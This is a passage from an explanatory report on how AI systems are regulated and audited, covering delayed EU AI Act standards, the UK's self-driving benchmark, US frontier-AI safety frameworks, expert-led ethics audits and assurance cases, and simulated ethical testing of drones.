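A hiring tool that needs an independent auditor in New York can therefore enter the European market on its provider's own assessment. Where harmonised standards are missing, a biometric provider must go to a notified body, but a provider of hiring software still assesses itself and must decide what to measure. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses.

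The 2026 regulation moved machinery, which includes some robots, out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add corresponding AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The delayed standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing the late standards as one reason. It also confirmed that a type and model of system on the market before the new date may stay there without meeting the rules unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time.

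The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The delay weakens the argument that standards can be written faster than laws, because these standards took longer than the statute and the legislature had to change the law to wait for them.

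In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by asking JTC 21 to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. A private committee's claim to speak for everyone with an interest depends largely on consensus, so using a small drafting group to save time somewhat weakens the committee's authority.

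One standard, EN 18286, is now in use. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and it took effect for the purposes of the Act on 14 October, when the Official Journal published a reference to it (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The other standards were still in development that month. EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A provider can use it to show that it manages its work properly, but the provider still has no harmonised standard for how accurate its system must be or how to measure bias.

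### Who sits on the committee

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. The public cannot find out whom they work for, because the committee's membership list gives only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about each other's identity or affiliation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no official figures on how many members come from industry.

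It did cite a questionnaire, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, maintained that a few large companies dominate the work. Both could be right, because a count of experts does not show who writes the drafts or has staff to attend every meeting. The "independents" category is also hard to interpret without knowing who their clients are, which Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose.

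Civil society does have a place in the process. EU law provides for four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting, and all four follow the committee's work:

- Small Business Standards leads the working group that is drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in every working group.
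- The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness.
- ECOS, the environmental coalition, mostly monitors the work.

The EU pays for much of this, with average annual grants ranging from €366,000 for the trade unions to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to telecoms. The Commission acknowledges that these groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. They can argue for a measure in the working groups, but the national standards bodies cast the formal votes.

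Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason to let industry experts take part, but it hardly justifies keeping their employers secret, since a committee can admit people with an interest and disclose it. The Commission gave a different reason for withholding working papers, saying that publication would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

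The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry in November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

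The AI Act separately requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which considers the people a system affects, before they use a high-risk system. Article 27 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*) applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and insurance. It exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with high-risk software does not have to carry out this assessment.

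The deployer describes how it will use the system, how often and for how long, and which groups the system is likely to affect. It then identifies the specific risks to those groups and explains what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Afterwards it notifies the national authority that supervises the market. The assessment has no score or pass mark, so a deployer can complete it properly and still conclude that a serious risk is acceptable.

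The Act mentions consulting affected people only in its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles. Under the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" representatives of the affected groups "where appropriate". Deployers are therefore not required to consult anyone. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, gives a department a few points for consultation.

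According to the legal scholar Gill-Pedro, the Commission's original proposal did not include the duty; the European Parliament added it, and member states contested the addition. Critics have faulted the final version for not requiring meaningful engagement with the people concerned. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, or ENNHRI (2025), considers such engagement essential to the assessment and has recommended a public consultation on the template questionnaire that deployers will use.

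That template may matter more than the recital, because its questions will shape what hundreds of deployers look for. Under the 2026 regulation, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is to write it as a questionnaire that lets deployers comply "in a simplified manner". To save work, deployers can also reuse parts of their existing data protection impact assessments, but an assessment written to protect personal data may barely cover other problems, such as a disabled claimant being unable to use the appeal form.

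### "Careful and competent" driving in the UK

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the same approach to vehicles, but leaves the measures to a government minister instead of a standards committee. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself "safely" and "legally". The Act defines these as driving to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction.

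When officials judge what is acceptable, they must take into account a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Secretary of State for Transport must prepare and lay before Parliament. Under the Act, the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and that their use makes British roads safer overall. The minister must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. This duty is firmer than anything in the EU's recital.

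The benchmark resembles the British test for careless driving, in which a court asks whether the defendant fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The court judges one incident after the fact, while a regulator has to judge a whole fleet, preferably before it causes any harm. Ordinary accident statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they don't show how careful drivers alone perform.

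Suppose human drivers have ten injury collisions for every 10 million miles, and four of the ten involve drink, speeding or distraction. Excluding those four gives a rough rate of six for careful and competent drivers. An automated vehicle with a rate of eight would be safer than the average driver but would fail the Act's benchmark. Excluding collisions caused by tiredness as well would make the benchmark stricter, so someone has to decide which human failings to exclude.

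Death rates are harder to measure because deaths are rare. Suppose careful drivers cause one death per 200 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate, the chance that it will drive *m* miles without a death is e^(−*m*/200 million), which falls to 5% at about 600 million miles. A fleet would need to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than careful drivers. No regulator can wait for this before authorising the first vehicle, so the evidence will have to include simulations, near misses and compliance with traffic rules, each of which needs its own threshold.

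In June 2025 the Department for Transport began collecting evidence on the principles and asked how it should interpret and assess the standard. At that point the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Act also requires continued monitoring of authorised vehicles against the principles, with annual public reports. The reports could show whether the chosen measures predicted safety on the road.

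### Frontier AI and frameworks that developers write

The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, have even fewer settled measures. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

American states leave still more to the developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer sets the thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could create such a risk, and describes how it will respond.

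A developer can therefore break the law by failing to follow its own framework. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards once a model succeeds in 20% of its simulated cyberattacks, and another promises them at 60%. Both companies' models then succeed in 40%, and neither company adds safeguards. The first has broken its promise and risks a fine, while the second has complied. This gives developers some reason to promise little, but publishing the frameworks gives them a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and rivals can compare them.

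New York's RAISE Act will apply similar duties from 1 January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers.

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find out whether a company follows its framework, which outsiders cannot easily do. But if the framework is the only criterion, the company with the 60% threshold would pass the audit by meeting a standard it wrote itself.

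The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, sets out voluntary commitments for developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications.

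*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

### Value choices presented as technical ones

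When the Ombudsman opened her inquiry, she said that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems in ways that protect fundamental rights (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). If so, a private committee is settling political questions, and its members' technical expertise gives them no special authority to do that.

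The word "accuracy" is enough to test the objection. Suppose a welfare agency uses software to flag fraudulent claims, and 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The software has two possible settings:

| | Strict setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 150 | 190 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 150 | 710 |
| Share of all claims classified correctly | 98% | 92.8% |
| Share of frauds caught | 75% | 95% |

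Only the strict setting would meet a standard that required 95% of all claims to be classified correctly, and only the wide one would meet a standard that required the software to catch 90% of frauds. Either standard could be described as specifying an "appropriate level" of accuracy. Engineers can calculate every number in the table, but their training does not prepare them to judge whether catching 40 more frauds justifies investigating 560 more honest people.

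The Commission responds that elected institutions keep control. Parliament and the member states wrote the requirements, the Commission reviews each standard, and Parliament or a member state can formally object to one even after publication. The Commission has rejected, for example, the existing international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. But the Commission also told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard followed the proper procedure and matches the law. Both accuracy standards in the example would match the law, so either could easily pass the review.

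A standards committee could require each provider to choose a suitable metric and justify it in writing, instead of setting a single figure for all of them. That would suit the variety of systems better, but it would leave the decision about honest claimants to the company selling the software, which in most cases also assesses its own conformity.

Public officials might not choose better measures, as New York's discarded comparison of average scores shows. But elected politicians could decide the questions that need no technical skill, such as how many honest people an agency may investigate for each fraud it catches, and leave the test method to specialists. The UK's Act comes closest to this. It specifies the kind of human driver the machine has to match, and a minister has to defend the remaining choices in Parliament. By contrast, members of JTC 21 debate accuracy measures in meetings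 whose minutes the public cannot read.

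## Expert-led standards and audits that start from ethical principles

Some frameworks begin with questions that no calculation could answer, such as how many honest claimants the welfare agency may investigate for each fraud it catches. They start from a principle such as fairness or respect for autonomy. Trained experts, often a mix of ethicists, lawyers, engineers and specialists in the field concerned, then work out what the principle requires of a particular system and what evidence would show that the system meets it.

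The argument for using experts is that someone must interpret a principle before anyone can check whether a system meets it. In *Ethical Assurance*, a paper from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, Burr and Leslie (2021) treat a principle as a reason for action that other reasons can outweigh. Its requirements depend on the setting. Explainability means something different for software that supports cancer treatment for consenting adults than it does in mental healthcare, where some patients lack the capacity to decide for themselves, so a single rule for both would fit one of them badly.

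Experts may also notice when a metric does not capture what it is meant to measure. Burr and Leslie give the example of software that predicts whether a child is "at risk", which its developers define as being taken into care by social services within six months of a visit. A model could predict this very accurately and still reflect the habits of social workers more than danger to children. A child protection expert will probably see the problem sooner than someone who has only the accuracy figure.

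Like the technical skill of a standards committee, however, this expertise does not give anyone the authority to choose between competing interpretations.

### Standards for design, transparency and management

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes many technical standards, published IEEE 7000 in 2021. It sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while a system is still on the drawing board:

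1. The design team describes how people will use the system and whom it could affect.
2. The team asks those people, or others who can speak for them, which values are at stake. It considers the system's benefits and harms, its effect on people's character and the duties it touches on, which correspond to three traditions in moral philosophy.
3. The team ranks the values, with the agreement of the organisation's leaders.
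4. It turns the values into ethical requirements, and those into technical ones.
5. It identifies the risk that the design will fail a requirement and changes the design to reduce that risk.

Suppose wheelchair users tell the maker of a delivery robot that they find it humiliating to back away from a dropped kerb because a robot is in the way. The value is dignity, the ethical requirement is that the robot gives way at dropped kerbs, and the technical requirement might be that it waits at least 1.5 metres from one whenever somebody approaches. The maker therefore consults affected people early, when their answers can still change the design. But the standard doesn't specify the values or the distance, so two companies could follow it and build robots that behave quite differently.

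IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, is much closer to a measurement. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 calls for documentation that explains how the system behaves, and level 2 adds interactive training. Level 3 lets the user ask the system why it just did something, and level 4 lets the user ask what it would do in another situation. A level 5 system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

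An auditor can check most of this by testing the robot, for example to see whether it has a function that explains its last action. Separate grades for each audience also prevent good transparency for one from hiding poor transparency for another. A robot might reach level 3 for the staff who operate it and level 0 for a pedestrian it has bumped into. But experts wrote the levels, and whoever applies the standard decides which level is good enough. A high level also shows only that an explanation is available, not that the pedestrian understood it.

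IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, with sets of criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An organisation seeking certification supplies evidence, trained assessors judge it against the applicable criteria, and a system that passes receives a certificate and a mark. This resembles the criterion audit, except that IEEE's experts, rather than a law, set the criteria.

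ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews. The organisation sets its own objectives, assesses its risks and its systems' possible effects on people, and chooses from a list of controls, explaining any it leaves out. An outside certifier then checks that all this exists and works as described. Suppose two firms that sell hiring software both hold the certificate. One has set a minimum impact ratio of 0.9 and the other 0.7, and each checks its figure every month. Both may have sound management systems, but a job applicant cannot tell from the certificate which firm's software is fairer.

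The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations that use it. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness, and groups an organisation's work under the headings of govern, map, measure and manage. The organisation selects its own metrics under "measure". It also decides how much risk to tolerate, and consultation of affected communities depends on that tolerance, so an organisation that accepts more risk may consult them less.

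Kim and colleagues class both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as tools that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. They cite an earlier study that found practitioners converging on the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act as reference points, but they consider both too broad to define good practice for an assessor.

Researchers at Oxford and Bologna designed capAI in 2022 for companies that would have to assess their own systems under the AI Act, then still a draft. A company internally reviews its system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. It also prepares a summary for the EU's public database and a scorecard, for customers and others, that describes the system's purpose, values, data and governance. Outsiders can read the scorecard but not the internal review. They can learn which values the company says it followed, but those who dislike these values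 have no formal way to change them.

### A Z-Inspection of a diabetes tool

Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on discussion among experts more than any of these standards does. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) summarises its three phases. The team first sets up the assessment, then identifies ethical, technical and legal issues, and finally tries to resolve them and makes recommendations.

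In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) applied the method to XPRS, a prototype from Seoul National University that shows which genes and variants contributed most to a patient's polygenic risk score. The score adds up the small effects of hundreds or thousands of genetic variants to estimate the patient's inherited risk of a disease, in this case type 2 diabetes. The developers hope doctors will use XPRS's charts to explain this risk to patients and to suggest, for example, more frequent glucose tests.

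The work went as follows:

1. **Forming the team.** Specialists in ethics, law, human rights, medicine and computing divided into three groups, one for ethics and law, one for healthcare and one for the technology.
2. **Writing scenarios.** The team described who would use the tool, at what point and with what expectations.
3. **Checking claims.** It treated the initial design as a claim and looked for evidence. The developers said that XPRS improved communication between doctors and patients, but nobody had tested this in practice.
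4. **Listing issues.** The groups worked separately at first, to avoid influencing each other, and wrote down problems in their own words. They then exchanged drafts.
5. **Mapping.** Each group matched its issues to four principles and seven requirements that an EU expert group had published, such as human oversight and non-discrimination. This gave a lawyer and a geneticist the same vocabulary.
6. **Recommending changes.** The team suggested a remedy for each problem.

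The healthcare group's first finding was that nobody had defined which medical decision the tool was supposed to support. It recommended spelling out the possible uses with endocrinologists and family doctors. It also pointed out that a technically correct explanation can be useless in a short consultation, and proposed separate versions for doctors and patients. Both the healthcare and technical groups wanted a warning for patients unlike those in the training data, which came from Korean and Japanese cohorts. The technical group judged that XPRS was not ready for clinical use.

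A fixed metric probably could not have produced the first of these findings, because an auditor could have measured the risk score's accuracy without asking what a doctor was meant to do with it. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) praises the method for avoiding this kind of simplification, and suggests using it before the more administrative steps of complying with the Act. A key feature, according to *Auditing of AI* (2024), is that the method gives experts from different backgrounds a structured way to reach agreement.

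However, this agreement is among experts. Beuthan and colleagues use "stakeholders" for those with direct ownership of the tool's development and deployment, which leaves out patients. They write that resolving ethical tensions requires understanding public opinion and that patient feedback will be important, but the medical findings came from working group meetings, some of which included the developers. Five of the sixteen authors, including the project's leader, belong to the graduate school where XPRS was developed. This is normal for a co-design project, which aims to improve a prototype, but it would be a serious weakness in an independent audit.

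The method also produces no score or verdict. A reader learns that XPRS has problems with clinical purpose, validity across populations and the use of genetic data, but not how many of them would have to be fixed before a hospital could responsibly buy it. Another team might have listed different problems, and the mapping step would put both lists under the same headings without showing which problems were worse.

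### Assurance cases for ethics

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated goal in a stated setting. Engineers use such arguments for safety, a practice that *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces to the British nuclear industry in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators set the goals and left operators to show how they would meet them, for much the same reasons that lawmakers now leave measures to standards bodies. Researchers at the University of York and the Turing Institute have extended the method from safety to ethics.

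#### The York version

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) provides a template built on four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respecting human autonomy. Transparency supports all four. The paper illustrates the template with an imagined robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station.

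The people preparing the case first list every group that the service might benefit, such as passengers, residents and the taxi company. They describe the type of each benefit, its likelihood and its importance to the group, with evidence. They do the same for the harms that would remain after safety measures. A third list covers limits on people's autonomy, including whether the taxi responds to facts that the people around it would consider relevant. For example, a passenger travelling alone at night might not want it to stop for a drunken stag party.

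The next step, the justice argument, is to compare the three lists. No group may bear only risks. Pedestrians who gain little and taxi drivers who could lose their work must receive some further benefit or compensation. The service must not entrench existing inequalities, as it might if disabled passengers could not use it. Finally, a multidisciplinary team and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss the overall distribution and adjust it until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise.

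If the team cannot get rid of an unacceptable combination, such as one group bearing only risks, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system. Their overall test is whether affected people "could not reasonably reject" the decision to use it. They take this idea from the social contract tradition in philosophy, especially from T. M. Scanlon, who asks which arrangements people could justify to one another.

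The word "reasonably" means that an objection alone cannot rule out an arrangement, since, as Porter and colleagues point out, anyone can object to anything. A taxi company therefore cannot block every arrangement that reduces its profits. But someone must judge whether the residents' objection is reasonable, and the residents have little protection if that person works for the operator. Porter and colleagues warn against letting the richest and loudest parties dominate the discussion. They leave open how to measure the importance of a benefit and how much psychological harm or loss of privacy is tolerable, and an auditor would need both answers to reach a verdict.

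#### The Turing Institute version

Burr and Leslie leave more of the argument for the project team to write. The team chooses an ethical goal and states it for a particular system and setting. "This tool is fair" would be too vague, but "The use of this tool by hospital staff helps advance health equity" is better if the team also defines health equity. The team then lists the properties that the system and the project must have to meet the goal, and collects evidence for each.

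The last element is the *warrant*, the reason the evidence supports the claim. Burr and Leslie take the term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. If you hear a knock and conclude that your friend is at the door, the warrant is that you were expecting your friend then. In an ethics case, the evidence might be a test showing that a model's outputs meet a certain mathematical condition, and the claim might be that the model is fair. The warrant is then the reason that condition is the right definition of fairness for this hospital. Burr and Leslie suggest that the warrant could be that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the condition after deliberation.

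Participation is then part of the evidence, which gives affected people more influence than an interview would. An auditor should still ask who selected the representative group and which options it was given.

Habli and colleagues describe the Turing approach as bottom-up. Porter and colleagues call their own a hybrid, because they write the template and intend affected people to help complete and revise it. The Alan Turing Institute and the University of York now share an open-source tool for building these cases, described in their *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) uses the tool for a digital twin, or simulated copy, of the airspace between British airports. The University of York's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems* describes a project on mobile robots and digital healthcare.

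### A short case for a dressing robot

Habli and colleagues discuss a robot that helps people with limited mobility to get dressed at home. It can control the curtains, lights and heating, and a remote support team can monitor it. A short assurance case for privacy might look like this, with invented evidence:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The robot protects the user's privacy while it helps an adult to dress at home |
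| Supporting claim A | It closes the curtains before it starts, unless the user tells it not to |
| Evidence for A | 300 test dressings in ten homes, with no failures |
| Supporting claim B | Support staff cannot switch on the camera during dressing without the user's permission |
| Evidence for B | A mathematical check of the control software, and access logs from a three-month trial |
| Argument | Windows and the camera are the two ways in which outsiders could see the user undressed, and both claims together rule them out |

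*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim also name the version of the system, its tasks and operating conditions, and the criteria for acceptable risk. The claim here lacks those risk criteria, and the omission matters. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 tests without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tests therefore give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Someone who dresses and undresses with the robot's help every day uses it 730 times a year, so at a rate just under 1% the curtains would stay open about seven times a year. The user should be asked whether that is acceptable before a statistician is.

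The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If all ten homes had the same curtain motor, 300 successes might show little about any other motor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes.

Formal verification can strengthen part of the evidence for the camera. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, translate written requirements into formal statements with templates, then use model checking and theorem proving to check whether a model of the robot's software satisfies them. This could prove that the modelled software never switches on the camera without permission, but not that a user with dementia understood the robot's request.

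An auditor can challenge the argument without disputing any of the evidence. For example, a visiting nurse could walk in, which is a third way the user could be seen. Or the user might fall while undressed and be unable to answer. The privacy rule would then stop the support team from seeing that the user needs an ambulance. The developer would have to add an exception for emergencies, and somebody would have to decide what counts as one. Setting out the case in this form would let a nurse or a relative spot either problem without reading any code.

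### How much each framework settles

The frameworks differ in how much they fix in advance and in what an affected person can do about the result.

| Framework | Who chooses the criteria | Is there a number? | Is there a pass mark? | Can affected people veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | The design team, after consulting others | Only if the team sets one | No | No |
| IEEE 7001 | IEEE's experts | Level 0 to 5 for each audience | Only if the person applying it sets one | No |
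| CertifAIEd | IEEE's experts | No single score | Yes, for the certificate | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The standard for management, the organisation for its systems | Only if the organisation sets one | Yes, for the management system | No |
| NIST framework | The organisation | The organisation picks its metrics | No | No |
| capAI | Its designers and the company | No single score | No numerical one | No |
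| Z-Inspection | The expert team, using the EU group's requirements | No | No | No |
| York assurance case | Its designers, then the project team with affected people | Where the evidence contains one | No group may bear only risk, and nobody could reasonably reject the result | Only if others accept the objection as reasonable |
| Turing assurance case | The project team with affected people | Where the evidence contains one | The reader judges the argument | No |

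The entries in the veto column are nearly all the same. In every row, the people who will live with the system depend on someone else to act on what they say. A veto would let one group stop a service that many others need, and the York test is meant to avoid this by calling for reasons.

### What reviews of tools and trust marks found

A trust mark is a label or certificate that tells customers a system or company has met certain criteria. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) examined the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In July 2025 it contained 938 tools, of which 24 were trust or quality marks. The researchers counted how many tools served each ethical objective. They also counted the marks by intended user and by the stages of a system's life they covered.

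Transparency was the tools' most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental effects. The tools focused more on testing finished systems and monitoring them in use than on design and data collection. Most were for developers, data scientists and business leaders, and few were for policymakers or the public sector. Papademas and colleagues infer that organisations measure what is easiest or most in demand, and that a principle everyone endorses may therefore have hardly any tools that address it.

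These figures count catalogue entries. The researchers used the OECD's own labels without checking them, and the catalogue may miss many schemes. With only 24 marks, a few additions could change the pattern. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies use the marks to police themselves, but their data does not establish this, because a mark intended for developers may still depend on an independent assessor. The researchers also did not test whether systems with a mark treat people better than systems without one.

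Kim and colleagues tested only their own third-party assurance process, but in more depth. For each item in the rubric, the assessor grades the team's process and the outcome it achieved separately, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The assessor then combines these grades into one of four overall ratings, from inadequate access to compliance with best practice.

They tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents in a large private firm, and they interviewed four people who had worked on it. The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people about it. They also gave six experts in auditing and governance a ten-minute presentation of the method and asked for their views.

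The interviews revealed problems that testing the software would probably have missed. Managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI. The team had not properly consulted the staff who would use it, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The firm never deployed the tool. At the housing agency, three successive teams had worked on the system, and each took some knowledge with it when it left. Kim and colleagues conclude that an assessment is most valuable at the start, when an organisation can still easily drop a bad idea.

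Most of the experts thought the method sound and easy to learn. Several worried that assessors would differ in skill and judgement, and one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for a third-party assessment. The experts were giving their impressions of a method they had not used, and the researchers had found them through their own contacts and referrals. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers sponsors the university centre that helped fund the research, and large accounting firms could expect to sell this kind of service.

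### Whether these audits examine paperwork or effects

Critics of expert-led audits say that auditors read policies and interview managers but don't study the people the system affects. Kim and colleagues' pilots partly support this criticism. The method grades outcomes as well as processes, but in the pilots the researchers collected no data on model performance and interviewed nobody who needed housing. One outcome item in the rubric is how well a system fits the organisation's business model, which is unlikely to matter much to a homeless applicant. An agency staff member doubted that such applicants would understand the interview questions.

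Safety engineering offers a worse precedent. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, although BAE Systems had produced a safety case for it. An independent review found that the document had missed the key dangers and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Preparing it had become a box-ticking exercise. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen with any safety case, and that organisations adopt the method because it seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

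Burr and Leslie reply that the Nimrod case failed because of the culture of the organisation that produced it, and that an ethics case open to outside challenge is more likely to expose a weak argument. The second point is stronger. Blaming the culture does little to defend the method, since nearly any method would work in an organisation that already cared about the answer. Outside challenge is a real safeguard, but only if the developer publishes enough of the case for critics to find its flaws.

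There is also the practical reply that a system has no effects to measure until it is in use, and by the time they appear it may be too late to prevent them. Before then, auditors can only examine the process, which would have been enough in the tagging project. The lack of proof that safety cases work is also partly a measurement problem. Burr and Leslie cite Sujan and Habli, who point out that the disasters safety cases are meant to prevent are rare, and that practice varies so much between industries that it is hard to tell which part of it is effective.

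These replies justify examining the process before launch but not stopping there, and the frameworks differ in how much more they require. A firm can keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without showing the certifier that applicants from different groups fare equally well, unless it has made that one of its own objectives. The York template requires evidence that each benefit continues for as long as the system is in use, so a robo-taxi operator that promised cleaner air would have to keep measuring air quality. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a better process leads to better outcomes, and that doing so would take studies over several years.

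An expert audit can at least establish that information about a system's effects is missing. One staff member who was going to use the housing tool had wanted to know how it would affect applicants, and told the researchers there was no way to find out.

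## Automated ethical testing of drones and other machines

Some engineers test a system in many simulated situations to find out how it will affect people before anyone depends on it. They record what it does and use software to calculate a score or choose the next situation. In 2026 two research teams published methods that do this with ethical criteria. REBAR scores a military drone against principles of the US Department of Defense. SEED-SET searches for the test cases that matter most to a given stakeholder, and its developers tried it on power grids, a firefighting drone and route planning.

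### The engineers' case

A written principle, such as an instruction to minimise unintended bias, cannot be run as a test because it does not specify what to simulate, what to record or how bad a result has to be to count as a failure. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes et al., 2026) describes existing ethics frameworks as mostly qualitative and more concerned with how people design a system than with testing it. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li et al., 2026) likewise describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and similar guidelines as useful but not concrete enough for testing a whole system.

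Trials of real machines give concrete results, but each one takes money and staff, and testing an armed drone near bystanders would endanger them. A simulator can run thousands of variations overnight and may reveal problems that no rule-writer thought of. SEED-SET's senior author, Chuchu Fan, argues in MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* that safeguards "can only prevent the things we can imagine happening".

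A test also needs a right answer to compare the machine's behaviour with, and people rarely all agree on the right answer to an ethical question. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that ethical behaviour therefore cannot be benchmarked, and that the variety of real situations would make it impossible even if this philosophical argument were wrong.

Engineers have found ways to test machines without settling what the right action is. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how driverless cars behave when a collision is unavoidable. It compares a car's behaviour in pairs of related scenarios, using relations derived from moral experiments and social science theories, so testers need not specify the right action in each case. If a car swerves to avoid one pedestrian but does not swerve when a tester adds a second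 beside the first, something is probably wrong, whatever one thinks about swerving. REBAR takes a simpler approach and treats the military's own principles as the right answer.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

That choice came from the funder. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for early-stage research for the US military, opened a programme called ASIMOV in January 2024. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, and refers to the writer Isaac Asimov and his laws of robotics. (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents a different ASIMOV benchmark, which includes questions about ethical dilemmas for the models that control robots.)

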